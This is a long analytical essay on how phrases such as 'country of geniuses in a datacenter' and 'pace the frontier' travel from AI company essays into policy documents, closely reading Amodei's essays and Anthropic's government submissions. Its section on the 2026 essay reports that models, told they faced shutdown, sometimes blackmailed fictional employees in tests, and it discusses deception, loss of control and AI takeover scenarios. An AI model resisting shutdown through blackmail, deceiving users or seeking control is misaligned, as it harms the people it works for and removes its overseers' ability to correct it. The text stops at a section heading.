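# "A country of geniuses in a datacenter" and other AI company phrases in policy debate

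## What the phrases are and how to judge what they carry

The heads of large AI companies publish essays about where the technology is going, and some of their phrases have since turned up in company submissions to governments, testimony to the US Congress, ministers' speeches and the news. The best known is "country of geniuses in a datacenter" (a datacenter is a building full of networked computers). It comes from Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he used it to sum up an AI system that would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, work alone for days or weeks and run in millions of copies. Amodei and Anthropic call such a system "powerful AI".

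In the essay, the phrase comes with thousands of words of argument. A minister who borrows it for a speech takes only the phrase and chooses a new context, which might be a promise of cures, a warning about China, a warning about the AI systems themselves, or very little. To find out what meaning a phrase brought into policy, one has to read the words around it each time it was used.

### Five phrases and where they came from

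A few weeks before Amodei's essay, Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, offered a name for the coming era in *The Intelligence Age* (Altman, 2024). He argued that current methods of training AI, given enough money and computing power, had brought humanity to the threshold of superintelligence, and that everyone could share in the resulting abundance if computing became cheap. A day later, Morris (2024) reported the essay for Fortune in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence could be just ‘a few thousand days’*. Morris led with that forecast and gave the new name for the era in the second paragraph.

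"Superintelligence", meaning AI well beyond human ability, is older than either company. The philosopher Nick Bostrom used it as a book title in 2014. "Frontier AI", which refers to the most capable models of the day, also has no single author. It was common in policy writing by 2023, but its meaning remained vague. In early 2025, the Center for AI Policy was still asking the US government for a clear definition, according to Just Security, a law and policy site.

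The newest phrase, "pace the frontier", came from company staff. In July 2026, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement with 1,386 signatures from employees of frontier AI companies, called on the US government to support international work on tools "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Amodei (2026) took up the phrase that September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which linked to the employees' statement, and used it again in the title of a November sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026).

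| Phrase | Author or origin | Date | First text |
|---|---|---|---|
| "country of geniuses in a datacenter" | Amodei, Anthropic | October 2024 | *Machines of Loving Grace* |
| "the Intelligence Age" | Altman, OpenAI | 23 September 2024 | *The Intelligence Age* |
| "superintelligence" | No company; older academic term | 2014 or earlier | No agreed first text; title of Bostrom's 2014 book |
| "frontier AI" | No single author | Common by 2023 | No agreed first text |
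| "pace the frontier" | Employees of frontier AI companies | July 2026 | *Pacing the Frontier* |

### The documents through which they travel

A request for information (RFI) is a US agency's public call for comments before it writes a policy. Anyone may answer, and the agency need not take the advice. In February 2025 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) issued one to prepare the AI Action Plan, which the Trump administration published that July. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all sent comments before the 15 March deadline, as did think tanks, a business lobby and an association of news publishers. A company's policy staff write these comments for the officials who will draft the plan, and presumably consider what those officials already want. OSTP wanted advice on American leadership in AI, and Just Security found concern about China's progress in nearly every submission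 it reviewed.

A witness testifying to Congress sends the committee a written statement before the hearing, usually prepared with help from company staff, and the committee puts it on the record. At the hearing, the witness summarises the statement in about five minutes and then takes questions. This matters for tracing phrases because the written statement is planned, whereas during questioning a witness can repeat a phrase that a legislator used first, which is a much less deliberate choice.

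Civil servants and political advisers draft most of what a minister reads out. They write for the people in the room and for the reporters, companies and foreign governments who will read the transcript afterwards and take its wording as the government's own view. A wire story is a report that a news agency such as Reuters or the Associated Press supplies to subscribing newspapers and broadcasters. Many of them print it almost unchanged, so one reporter's choice of words can appear on dozens of sites within the hour, but those copies count as one use.

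### Four kinds of claim

Four kinds of claim tend to stand near these phrases.

- A capability claim is a statement of what AI systems can or will be able to do. Altman's "It is possible that we will have superintelligence in a few thousand days" is one, with a rough date attached.
- An opportunity claim is a statement of benefits to be gained, such as growth, cures or national advantage. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, wrote to OSTP that AI-powered breakthroughs in medicine, climate science and materials were critical to progress.
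- A rivalry claim is a warning that a competing country may get the technology first. OpenAI's submission pointed to DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, as a sign of how fast the American lead was shrinking.
- A risk claim is a warning of harm from the systems themselves, from their misuse or from their economic effects. Anthropic's submission included one, about new models approaching the point where they could help somebody make biological or cyber weapons.

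Rivalry claims and risk claims are easy to confuse because both are alarming and both use the vocabulary of national security. The difference is in what causes the harm. OpenAI told OSTP that the freedom to train models on copyrighted text was a "matter of national security". The danger it described was a Chinese lead that the United States could never make up, so this is a rivalry claim. Anthropic's warning about weapons is also about national security, but it is a risk claim because the harm comes from what a person could do with the model, whoever built it. A sentence counts as both if it describes both kinds of harm, such as a hostile state getting ahead and then using its models for cyberattacks.

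A few claims don't fit any category. For example, the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, warned in the same round of comments that agencies might waste tax money on "snake oil" AI tools. This warning is mostly a doubt about capability. Grouping it with risk claims like Amodei's would confuse the worry that AI systems will do too little with the nearly opposite worry that they will do too much.

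### Three kinds of uptake

People repeat a phrase with different degrees of commitment. Some quote it, which means they name its author or use quotation marks. Reporters mostly do this. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), for example, introduced the country of geniuses with the words "what he calls". Companies do too. OpenAI's *Introducing the Intelligence Age*, written to explain the company's first television advertisement, credits "the Intelligence Age" to "Sam" in the body of the text but not in the title.

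That title is closer to adoption, which means using a phrase as part of one's own ordinary vocabulary. A joint statement by the legislators behind three state AI safety laws is a clearer case. The statement, which the New York State Assembly (2026) published in early September, called for coordinated initiatives to "pace the frontier of AI development". It did not put the phrase in quotation marks or name its author. By contrast, Congressman Josh Gottheimer (2026) was quoting when he backed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter by its title in a press statement a month earlier.

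The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Altman as saying, after Amodei's September essay, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier." This is a borderline case. It counts as quotation under the definition because Altman names Amodei, but he also makes the claim himself, unlike a reporter who writes "what he calls." Someone who quotes a phrase may therefore agree with it fully or not at all.

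An echo repeats the claim behind a phrase without using its words. For example, one signatory of *Pacing the Frontier* commented that the leading companies are very close to AI that can exceed the best people on almost every measure of intelligence. This is roughly Amodei's capability claim, but it doesn't mention a country, geniuses or a datacenter. Echoes are the weakest evidence that a phrase has spread, because many people in the field reached the same opinion independently of Amodei.

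### Where the risk claim stands

To judge what a phrase carries in a given document, find the phrase and then find the nearest risk claim. It can stand in one of four places:

1. inside the phrase itself;
2. in the same sentence;
3. elsewhere in the document;
4. nowhere.

The order reflects what is likely to remain when people quote the text. Someone who repeats only the phrase keeps only the risk stated in it. A reporter who quotes the whole sentence also keeps whatever else it contains. A risk claim four pages later reaches only people who read that far, which a busy official may not do.

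In an invented example, a minister says in a speech, "By 2030 a country of geniuses in a datacenter could be designing medicines for every hospital in this nation." The minister has adopted the phrase and made a capability claim and an opportunity claim, but no risk claim. The phrase itself doesn't carry one either, since "geniuses" is if anything a compliment. The speech therefore contains a risk claim only if the minister makes one elsewhere in it, for example by warning that such systems might escape human control.

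The minister could have said a little more: "By 2030 a country of geniuses in a datacenter could be designing medicines for every hospital in this nation, or a virus for anyone who asks." The phrase and the promise are the same, but the sentence now also contains a risk claim about misuse, and a newspaper that quotes the sentence will print both claims. If the minister had ended with "unless Beijing gets there first", the sentence would have sounded just as grave, but it would have contained no risk claim, like the shorter version, because that ending is a rivalry claim.

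Of these phrases, "pace the frontier" is the most likely to contain a claim about risk, because people seldom propose to control the speed of something unless they think that speed is dangerous. The phrase does not name the danger, perhaps deliberately. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, praised the letter for choosing "pacing" over "pause", "slowdown" or "shutdown" and for leaving the full scope of the threat unstated, which let people sign without endorsing any particular view of the risks. The state legislators did name the danger. Their sentence describes pacing as probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe, so anyone who copies the sentence includes the warning.

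Where the risk claim appears relative to a phrase can vary from one use to the next, even by the same author. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei discusses risk in the opening paragraphs, well away from the sentence that contains "country of geniuses". His January 2026 sequel, *The Adolescence of Technology*, is about the dangers of AI. Quartz counted the phrase twelve times in that essay and likened it to a threat assessment. An official who quotes "Amodei's country of geniuses" could mean either essay.

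The distinction between "same sentence" and "elsewhere" is crude. The signatory who expects AI to exceed the best people turns to unprecedented social and safety risks in the next sentence. That counts as "elsewhere", although anyone reading the first sentence would see the second. So a risk claim next to the phrase deserves more weight than one in an appendix. A rating of "nowhere" is not a criticism, since a short speech about hospital computers may not need a passage on bioweapons.

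### Limits of the method

The method relies on documents found by searching for the phrases. These can show that a particular person used a phrase on a particular occasion, and in what context. They are not a sample, because a search leaves out speeches and submissions that don't contain the phrase. We therefore can't use them to estimate how common a phrase is in AI policy, or what share of its uses come with a warning. Estimating either would require something like reading in full every speech by every technology minister over two years.

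Failure to find a phrase proves even less. Some hearings have no public transcript, search tools can miss text in scanned documents, and ministers don't always follow their scripts. The dates in the table are uncertain for the same reason, since an earlier use of "pace the frontier" may well exist in somebody's newsletter.

A shared phrase also does not prove that one text took it from another, and how strongly it suggests borrowing depends on the phrase. Two people are very unlikely to come up with "country of geniuses in a datacenter" independently, so an official who uses it almost certainly got it from Amodei, directly or indirectly. "Superintelligence" had been in circulation for at least a decade before Altman's essay, so a minister who uses it could have got it from many other sources. "Pace the frontier" is somewhere in between. The state legislators published before Amodei's September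 essay, and their wording omits only one word from the employees' "frontier of automated AI development". The employees' statement is therefore the likelier source, although the legislators do not name it.

Finally, people can use the same phrase to mean different things. Fortune (2026) found the language of the employees' letter careful and slightly vague, and the policy writer Leicht (2026) complained in the November essay *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that no one knows what pacing means or how to implement it. Requests for pacing do differ. The employees wanted governments to develop the tools for it, in case the world needs them. Amodei wrote that companies must keep training their models but improve them more slowly. In the New York State Assembly statement, legislators wanted the companies to agree on a framework at once and keep working together until safety progress had overtaken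 the race for capability.

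## What "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" meant in Amodei's essays

Amodei has published the same definition of a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" twice. He used it in October 2024 to estimate how fast AI could cure diseases, and in January 2026 to ask what a national security advisor should fear.

### Six properties and a summary

Amodei prefers the term "powerful AI" because he finds the usual one, artificial general intelligence or AGI, imprecise and loaded with science-fiction baggage. *Machines of Loving Grace* gives powerful AI six properties:

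1. It is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, such as biology, programming, mathematics, engineering and writing. It can prove unsolved theorems and write extremely good novels.
2. It can use everything that a person working remotely uses, including video, a mouse and keyboard, and the internet, and it does so with more skill than the most capable humans.
3. It takes on tasks that last hours, days or weeks and completes them on its own, asking for clarification when it needs to, like a smart employee.
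4. It has no body, but it can control existing tools, robots and laboratory equipment through a computer.
5. The computers that trained it can run millions of copies of it, and it takes in information and acts at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed.
6. The copies can work on unrelated tasks or collaborate, perhaps with some groups specially trained for particular jobs.

The next line reads, "We could summarize this as a 'country of geniuses in a datacenter'." "Geniuses" covers ability across fields. In a footnote Amodei defines intelligence as general problem-solving that applies in many domains, so he doesn't mean the kind of genius who is brilliant at chess and hopeless at everything else. "Country" covers the last two properties, the millions of fast copies and the way they divide up work. "In a datacenter" covers the missing body. A listener who has never seen the list could probably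 reconstruct most of it from these words, with one exception. No real country thinks ten times faster than its neighbours, so the speed is lost as soon as the phrase leaves the essay. (Anthropic later gave the White House a shortened version of the list.)

In the list, Amodei defines powerful AI without predicting when it will arrive. He thought it could arrive as early as 2026 or take much longer, and he set the question of timing aside to discuss the five to ten years after it arrives. Anyone who says a country of geniuses is coming by a certain date is adding a claim that isn't in the 2024 definition.

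### Copies times speed

Amodei does not multiply the number of copies by their speed in either essay, but the product gives a rough idea of how big a country he had in mind. The last column below shows that product, calculated from his figures, and counts one copy working at ten times human speed as ten people.

| Essay | Copies | Speed compared with a person | Equivalent number of people (arithmetic) |
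|---|---|---|---|
| *Machines of Loving Grace* | Each million | 10 to 100 times | 10 million to 100 million |
| *The Adolescence of Technology*, lowest speed given | 50 million | 10 times | 500 million |
| *The Adolescence of Technology*, top of the repeated definition | 50 million | 100 times | 5 billion |
| *The Adolescence of Technology*, "hundreds of times" taken as 200 | 50 million | 200 times | 10 billion |

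In the 2024 essay, Amodei says only "millions", so the first row shows what each million copies would add: a workforce between the populations of Portugal and Vietnam. The 2026 figures run from 500 million to more people than are alive because he gives the speed in three ways. He repeats the range of 10 to 100 times human speed, then writes in one sentence that AI systems can operate hundreds of times faster than humans and that the country can take ten cognitive actions for each one of ours. He doesn't explain the figure of ten, which may be a cautious one that allows for delays.

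Amodei based the original range of 10 to 100 times human speed on how fast models handle text. In a footnote to the 2024 essay, he notes that the models of the day could read a page in a couple of seconds and write one in maybe 20. If that is 10 to 100 times human speed, a person needs about 3 to 33 minutes to write a page, which sounds right. But text speed doesn't show that a model would solve a research problem ten times faster than a scientist.

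The multiplication also wrongly treats speed and numbers as interchangeable. A copy running at 100 times human speed could finish in one year a chain of reasoning that would take a person a century, which a hundred people at normal speed couldn't do if every step depended on the one before. But a hundred people have a hundred different educations to draw on, while a hundred copies of a model may have only one. The products in the table therefore measure the labour available, but give little indication of what it would achieve.

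### What the geniuses could not do

Amodei expects the country to achieve much less than the labour figures suggest. In biology, the field where he is most hopeful, he guesses that powerful AI could make major discoveries at least ten times as frequent, giving 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years. He is "very skeptical" that anyone could get 100 years of progress in one year.

He explains the gap with an idea from economics, comparing intelligence to pilots in an air force. Once the air force has run out of planes, hiring more pilots doesn't help much. He therefore asks what a project needs besides intelligence and how soon that runs short, and he names five things that could hold back even a very large number of geniuses.

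Cells and animals don't grow faster for a more intelligent scientist, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones. Data can be missing, as in particle physics, where talented researchers have plenty of theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them. Some systems are chaotic, so vastly more computing power predicts them only slightly further ahead. People also impose constraints through laws, habits and clinical trial rules, and Amodei thinks such constraints have held back nuclear power and supersonic flight. Physical laws set limits too, such as the minimum energy a computer needs to erase one bit of information.

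Amodei expects some of the limits on what intelligence can achieve to loosen with time. Geniuses who can't speed up an animal experiment, for example, might invent a laboratory method that replaces it. But he rejects the idea that superior intelligence would transform the world within days, writing that "even a new country of geniuses would hit up against these limits." In a footnote, he says that AI systems will probably build better AI systems, but that the effect will be smaller than people might imagine because factors other than intelligence will eventually limit what the smarter systems can do.

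### Risk in the 2024 essay

The phrase, or its short form "country of geniuses", occurs four times in *Machines of Loving Grace*, and none of those sentences includes a claim about risk. Amodei left risk out of them deliberately, because he set out to describe a world in which everything goes right. He opens by explaining that he and Anthropic usually talk about risks because market forces will deliver many of the benefits anyway, whereas people's actions can greatly change the risks. He adds that the risks are the only thing standing between humanity and a fundamentally positive future.

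After the introduction, Amodei mentions risk briefly in the passage on human constraints, about a page after the definition. He writes that an aligned AI, meaning one whose goals match what its makers intended, would not want to break laws or harm people. Of an unaligned AI, he says only that "we're back to talking about risks".

In the chapter on peace and governance, Amodei sees no strong reason to think that AI will favour democracy the way he thinks it will favour health, and he expects it to make propaganda and surveillance much more effective. He therefore wants a coalition of democracies to gain a clear lead in powerful AI by securing its supply chain, scaling quickly and keeping chips away from its adversaries. The coalition would then offer a share of the benefits to countries that support it. This is a claim about both rivalry and risk, but it comes thousands of words after the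 definition, in a chapter that doesn't mention the country of geniuses.

The risk claim closest to the phrase is economic. In the chapter on work, which comes after the chapters on curing disease, Amodei suggests that human labour may keep its value "even a little past the point" where the country of geniuses arrives. In the next paragraph, he expects AI to become so capable and cheap in the long run that the present economic system will no longer make sense.

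### The 2026 thought experiment

*The Adolescence of Technology* quotes the whole definition again and then takes the phrase literally. Amodei asks the reader to suppose that a country of 50 million people appears somewhere around 2027, each of them much more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, statesman or technologist. He asks the reader to imagine being the national security advisor of a major state, who has to decide what to worry about. He lists five worries, which depend on different assumptions about what the country wants and who controls it.

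Amodei treats the country as an actor with goals of its own. Its geniuses could divide their efforts among cyber operations, new physical technologies, statecraft and other work. He thinks the country would have "a fairly good shot" at taking over the world if it chose to. The best objection he can find is that the geniuses have no bodies, but he answers that they could take control of self-driving cars, build robots, or pay people to act for them. He spends much more effort on whether the country would choose to take over.

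Amodei considers an AI takeover a real risk because training produces strange behaviour that nobody predicted, and he expects some of it to be persistent and some to be destructive. He doesn't think first principles show that a takeover is likely. He disagrees with people who think that models trained to follow instructions can't turn on anyone, because models have already deceived and blackmailed people in tests. When Anthropic's researchers told Claude that it was going to be shut down, it sometimes blackmailed the fictional employees who controlled the shutdown, and models from the other major developers often did the same. He also disagrees with people who think that training will inevitably make powerful systems seek power, because he thinks they have mistaken a vague argument about incentives for a proof.

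**The country obeys anyone who hires it.** Amodei calls this "a country of mercenaries", and his main fear is biological weapons. People who want to kill at random usually lack the skill to release a plague, and those who have it usually have careers and a lot to lose. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that killed 14 people with sarin gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, also tried and failed to produce anthrax and Ebola. A model could supply the missing skill by coaching an ordinary person through every step. Amodei reports that by mid-2025 Anthropic's measurements showed models "perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success" in several relevant areas. He thinks the best counterargument is that most disturbed people wouldn't have the patience for months of work, but he replies that an attack only has to happen once. Because an attacker would need only one genius, Amodei changes his metaphor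 here to "a genius in everyone's pocket".

If one state's military controlled the whole "country of geniuses" and nobody else had anything similar, Amodei expects the result to resemble a war between humans and mice. That state could run swarms of armed drones, read the world's electronic communications, tailor propaganda to each person and get strategic advice from a "virtual Bismarck". He worries most about the Chinese Communist Party, followed by democracies with advanced AI, undemocratic countries that host large datacenters, and AI companies, including his own.

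In this chapter, Amodei uses the phrase to argue that the United States should not sell chips to China. He writes that China is several years behind in producing advanced chips, and that somebody will very likely build the country of geniuses during those years. He also doubts that nuclear weapons would deter such a country.

Even if the country is peaceful and trades with everyone, it could put people out of work. Amodei repeats his 2025 prediction that AI could displace half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. He says his phrase suggests that AI will have a very wide range of human cognitive abilities, perhaps all of them, and he expects this breadth to make the disruption worse than earlier ones. For example, someone who loses a job in finance can't move to law or consulting if AI is displacing workers there at the same time.

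**The country changes the world too quickly.** Amodei uses this category for things nobody has thought of yet. His examples include attempts to raise human intelligence that also make people unstable, and people who let an AI system tell them what to do and say all day.

Amodei thinks a competent official would probably call this situation "the single most serious national security threat we've faced in a century, possibly ever". He also says humanity's odds are good if it acts decisively and carefully. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) covered the essay for Fortune in *Country of geniuses in a data center*, under a headline that presented the imaginary country as a prediction about every AI cluster.

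The 2026 essay drops the five limits, except for a clause in the repeated definition which says that the response time of the physical world may slow the model down. AI that builds AI has moved from a footnote into the main argument. Amodei now says that this loop has already started, that it may be only one or two years from running without people, and that whoever leads could pull further ahead with each generation. These changes make the country look more dangerous than it did in 2024. That is partly fair, since cyberattacks and propaganda campaigns don't depend on slow biological processes such as cell growth. But building a drone army requires factories and materials, so the 2024 limits should still apply to it.

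### What the word "country" implies

The system Amodei defines has a population, a will, borders and rivals, as a country does, but each only to a limited extent.

The country metaphor makes the AI system seem slower to grow and harder to get rid of than it might be. A country's population grows over decades, whereas the number of copies of the system depends on how many chips somebody has bought, so it could double when a new datacenter opens and fall to zero when the owner switches the machines off.

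The word "country" also suggests independence. The 2024 list compares the model to a smart employee, who would have a boss, whereas a country decides for itself, at least in principle. The metaphor adds this independence, and in 2026 Amodei treats it as an open question. He admits that the analogy is imperfect here because the geniuses might be anything from completely obedient to alien in their motives.

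A datacenter stands inside an existing country, under its laws and on its electricity grid, which ought to make it easier to control than a foreign state. Its location also means that the host government could seize it, which is one of Amodei's worries about large datacenters in undemocratic countries. The geniuses can still work for customers in any country, since they have internet access.

The implication of "country" most useful to a politician is that it has rivals. Someone who hears about a country of geniuses may well ask whose it is, and then think that their own side needs a bigger one. Amodei reasons this way himself when he argues that only a "comparably smart and numerous" country of geniuses could defend people against one controlled by an autocracy. "A workforce of geniuses" would have summarized the 2024 list about as well, without suggesting an arms race so easily.

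### What it hides

The metaphor leaves out the owner, because nobody owns a country. In Amodei's thought experiment, the country of geniuses simply appears, and he raises the possibility that somebody "built and controlled" it only in his third worry. Any real one would have a builder, which at present would most likely be a company such as Anthropic. *Dario Amodei's Vision*, e-Discovery Team's approving review of the 2024 essay, compared the phrase to the story of the genie in a bottle, which represents ownership better because a genie serves whoever has the bottle.

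Ownership matters for money as well as for security. If the country of geniuses arrives, Amodei imagines AI companies, chip makers and related businesses taking in about $3 trillion a year, with personal fortunes well into the trillions. That income would go to the companies and their shareholders, whereas the citizens of an ordinary country would keep at least part of what they earned. Amodei discusses this danger at length and calls it "somewhat awkward" to list AI companies among the threats when he runs one. He writes that the main thing these companies lack is the legitimacy and infrastructure of a state, though his own phrase describes their future product as a country.

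The metaphor also leaves out how similar the geniuses would be. Fifty million human geniuses would disagree with each other, and a conspiracy among them would probably leak, but copies of one model have the same training, so they may all make the same mistake. Amodei raises a version of this problem when he considers whether different AI systems could keep each other in check, as people do. He doubts it because companies use similar training techniques that could fail together, and because all the systems may come from a very small number of base models (general-purpose models that developers adapt into finished products).

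Shared errors would reduce the benefits Amodei hoped for in 2024 and increase the dangers he feared in 2026. If every copy has the same blind spot, additional copies are unlikely to notice what the others missed, so adding copies helps research less than adding people would. And if one copy develops a destructive goal, it may not need to persuade the others, because they may already share it.

### Whether the warning was there from the start

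At least one reader raised a similar warning before Amodei's 2026 essay. The post *Dario Amodei's "Machines of Loving Grace" sound incredibly dangerous, for Humans* imagines humans as the geniuses in a datacenter run by less intelligent beings, and asks whether the humans could use robots to take control of the world outside. It then asks what "Bad Actors" could make the geniuses do if they seized the building. These scenarios are close to the first three threats in Amodei's list.

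thezvi, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, judged the 2026 essay entirely consistent with what Amodei had said before. That is fair as a description of his opinions, since he had been warning about AI for years. It doesn't follow that the phrase expressed those opinions. UIC Law Library's *Navigating the Anthropic CEO's Technological Adolescence* called the 2024 essay a travel brochure and the 2026 one a survival manual, and the phrase was written for the brochure.

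The word "country" can suggest a warning, because countries have armies and interests. But readers would have to ask what the inhabitants want, or who might capture them, and "geniuses" doesn't encourage either question. The e-Discovery Team reviewer went straight from the genie to the wonders that AI could bring. Amodei also made little use of "country" in 2024. When he explains how AI would speed up medicine, he calls it "a virtual biologist" that directs experiments the way a senior scientist directs graduate students. The 2026 warning therefore comes from the security advisor, the list of worries and the chapters that follow, not from the phrase.

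In a later essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei uses the phrase without explaining it. He complains that in the years Congress can take to act, AI can go "from an amusing toy to the full country of geniuses". He writes that powerful AI is still a year or two away if progress continues, but he thinks the risks are already clear enough for binding rules. He wants outside experts to test the most powerful models for cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks, and for the danger that automated AI research could speed up the others. He also wants the government to have the power to block a model that fails.

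## Anthropic's statements and submissions to governments

Between January 2025 and September 2026, Amodei and Anthropic used the phrase with officials in Washington, Paris and New Delhi and, by one reporter's account, with the UN Security Council. Their requests ranged from a ban on selling one kind of chip to new questions in a US Census Bureau survey. The dangers they mentioned alongside the phrase varied with the audience and changed within about a month in early 2025.

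### Two countries of geniuses

In January 2025, the Chinese developer DeepSeek released R1, a model trained to reason step by step, and the stock price of the American chip maker Nvidia fell by 17%. Amodei (2025), in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, argued that US restrictions on selling chips to China mattered more than ever, although they might seem pointless if a Chinese company could nearly match American models for much less money.

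Amodei first argued that spending more on training gives smoothly better results, so if a $1 million model solves 20% of some set of coding tasks, a $10 million model might solve 40%. Engineers also keep finding ways to get the same result for less, and he guessed that this cuts the cost of a given level of ability to about a quarter each year. V3, the model from which DeepSeek built R1, was weaker than the leading American models. He put that gap at a factor of two in training cost, which he considered generous to DeepSeek. Together, the two factors meant that V3 would have been on trend if it had cost an eighth as much to train as American models from a year earlier. He added that Anthropic had spent a few tens of millions of dollars, not billions, on training Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

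Amodei argued that cheaper training doesn't reduce demand for chips, because companies spend the savings on smarter models. He expected total spending to rise until somebody built AI that was smarter than almost all humans at almost all things, most likely in 2026 or 2027. Building it would take millions of chips and tens of billions of dollars. DeepSeek reportedly had about 50,000 suitable chips, worth around $1 billion. Amodei accepted that smugglers could supply tens of thousands of chips but thought they would struggle to hide a trade worth $10 billion or more.

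If export controls kept China from getting millions of chips, only the United States and its allies would have such models, at least for a while, and they might make their lead permanent by using AI to build better AI. If they didn't, both sides would have what Amodei called "countries of geniuses in a datacenter".

The 2024 essay described one country of geniuses without saying who owned it, but the later essay described two, one American and one Chinese. 404 Media's *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China's Access to AI Chips Is Existentially Important* quotes the passage and the sentences after it, in which Amodei says that China could direct more of its talent and money to military uses and take a commanding lead. This claim is mainly about rivalry but partly about misuse, since some of the harm would come from what an army did with the systems. The main text of the later essay doesn't mention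 models that escape control or terrorists who use them to make weapons. Amodei asked for well-enforced export controls and a ban on the H20, a chip that Nvidia could still legally sell to China.

A LessWrong post, *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls*, objects that if such models appear in 2026 or 2027, China and several other countries could steal the first ones almost immediately, and the chips used for training would no longer matter. The post also offers a charitable reply, that a thief might not have enough computing power to run the stolen model on a competitive scale. China could then have geniuses, but too few to make up a country. This is a good reply, but it works only if the number of copies matters as much as their intelligence.

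Soon afterwards, ChinaTalk, a podcast and newsletter about China and technology, asked Amodei how rapid AI progress might turn into national power. He answered with the phrase. He said it described what all the companies were trying to build and was "very evocative for understanding the implications".

### "An entirely new state"

In February 2025 the French government hosted the AI Action Summit in Paris, part of a series of international meetings that began in Britain in 2023. Anthropic published a statement by Amodei that thanked the hosts but called the summit a "missed opportunity". He wrote that, possibly by 2026 or 2027 and almost certainly by 2030, AI would be best thought of as "an entirely new state populated by highly intelligent people appearing on the global stage", which he called a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

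Here Amodei explained the "country" part of the metaphor to diplomats, who would ask of any new state whose ally it is, what it wants and whether it is armed. His sentence mentions only "profound economic, societal, and security implications", which could be good or bad. In the next sentence, he promises greater opportunities than any earlier technology had brought and warns of "serious risks to be managed". By the test, this risk claim counts as being elsewhere in the document, though it is only one sentence away.

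Amodei then set out three concerns. First, he wanted democracies to lead in AI so that authoritarian countries couldn't use it to dominate the world militarily, which combines a claim about rivalry with one about risk. Second, he warned that terrorists and other non-state groups could misuse AI to make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and that powerful systems could be dangerous in themselves. To support the warning about the systems themselves, he cited a report by nearly 100 experts that discussed loss of control, and Anthropic's own evidence that models can deceive their users even when their training looks innocuous. His third concern was economic. He used the phrase a second time here, writing that a country of geniuses "could represent the largest change to the global labor market in human history". The preceding sentence calls AI potentially "highly disruptive", so this is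 the closest the statement comes to linking the phrase to a risk.

Most of the requests were general. Amodei wanted governments to pay more attention to the chip supply chain and to enforce openness about the safety plans that more than 16 companies had promised to follow. He asked them to help measure AI's dangers, partly through outside evaluators. He also wanted them to track its effects on the economy and eventually make sure that everyone shared in the gains. Almost none of these requests depend on a country of geniuses arriving by 2027. But if it did arrive by then, the next summit might be one of the last chances to discuss it beforehand, which explains the statement's impatient tone.

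### Four properties out of six

About a month later, Anthropic (2025) answered the White House's request for information on the AI Action Plan. The ten-page submission of 6 March opens with support for "America's dominance and leadership" in AI and predicts that companies will build powerful AI "during this Administration". On the second page it defines powerful AI by four properties: Nobel-level ability, full use of a computer, the ability to do long tasks alone and control of physical equipment. These are the first four items on Amodei's 2024 list, lightly edited to remove writing from the example fields and add manufacturing tools. The submission omits the fifth and sixth items, which describe the millions of fast copies and how they divide up work.

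Without those items, the list describes one extremely able remote employee, but Anthropic then says it is useful to think of powerful AI as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". The phrase summarised the list in the 2024 essay, *Machines of Loving Grace*, but here it adds a population that the list doesn't mention. The only explanation of "country" is a remark that powerful AI would be "a concentration of intellectual capability", which is too broad to convey a large population. A footnote cites the essay, but an official who didn't look it up could reasonably have taken "country" as a figure of speech for "very clever".

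The omission also weakened Anthropic's case. One of its requests was to stop sales of the H20, which it described as worse than Nvidia's H100 for the initial training of a model but excellent at generating text. Anthropic said this ability matters for reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model produces many attempts at a task and learns from the successful ones. But a finished model also generates text whenever it is used, so a country with more H20s could run more geniuses. Anthropic could have made this argument in one sentence by including Amodei's fifth property.

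Anthropic also published a short public summary of the submission. It repeats the four properties without the phrase and makes the forecast firmer. The submission said that powerful AI "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". The summary says that Anthropic expects it "will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027" and attributes this prediction to Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*. But that essay says that powerful AI could come as early as 2026 or take much longer.

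### Weapons, thieves and adversaries

The first risk claim in the submission comes about a page after the phrase, in the chapter on testing. A heading between the two is about taking the "opportunities and risks of powerful AI" seriously, but the text under it mentions only tremendous "implications". In the testing chapter, Anthropic reported that its newest model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, showed "concerning improvements" in its ability to help with parts of biological weapons development. It also reported that DeepSeek's R1 answered most of its questions about biological weapons, even when the questioner was obviously malicious. Anthropic conceded that R1 wasn't capable enough to be a direct threat to national security, but presented it as a reason to prepare for models that might be.

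The other dangers are cyberattack, theft and foreign rivals. Anthropic warned that the theft of a single leading model could damage the whole system of export controls, because the model contains the results of computing power that the controls were meant to deny. This partly answers the objection on LessWrong. In the chapter on energy, Anthropic wrote of "serious risks to America's technological leadership" if companies had to move abroad to find electricity. These risks mainly concern foreign rivals, although Anthropic also feared that models built abroad might lack proper security.

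This document barely mentions models that act against their makers' wishes. The closest it comes is the last of eight security measures, a proposed study of how to "ensure sufficient control over and security of highly agentic models", meaning models that act with little supervision. Loss of control and deceptive models had taken up much of a paragraph in the Paris statement. Anthropic surely hadn't changed its opinion in the month between the two, but it was addressing a different audience. Officials who knew the phrase only from this document would have connected it with bioweapons and China.

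The second use of the phrase opens the chapter on economic monitoring. Anthropic wrote that technology equivalent to a "country of geniuses inside a datacenter" "will fundamentally transform our economy", and that the government must watch closely to make sure Americans thrive. The chapter mentions labour markets and possible changes to the tax base, but not unemployment. Readers could infer an economic risk, but Anthropic didn't state one as plainly as Amodei had in Paris.

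### What Anthropic wanted from Washington

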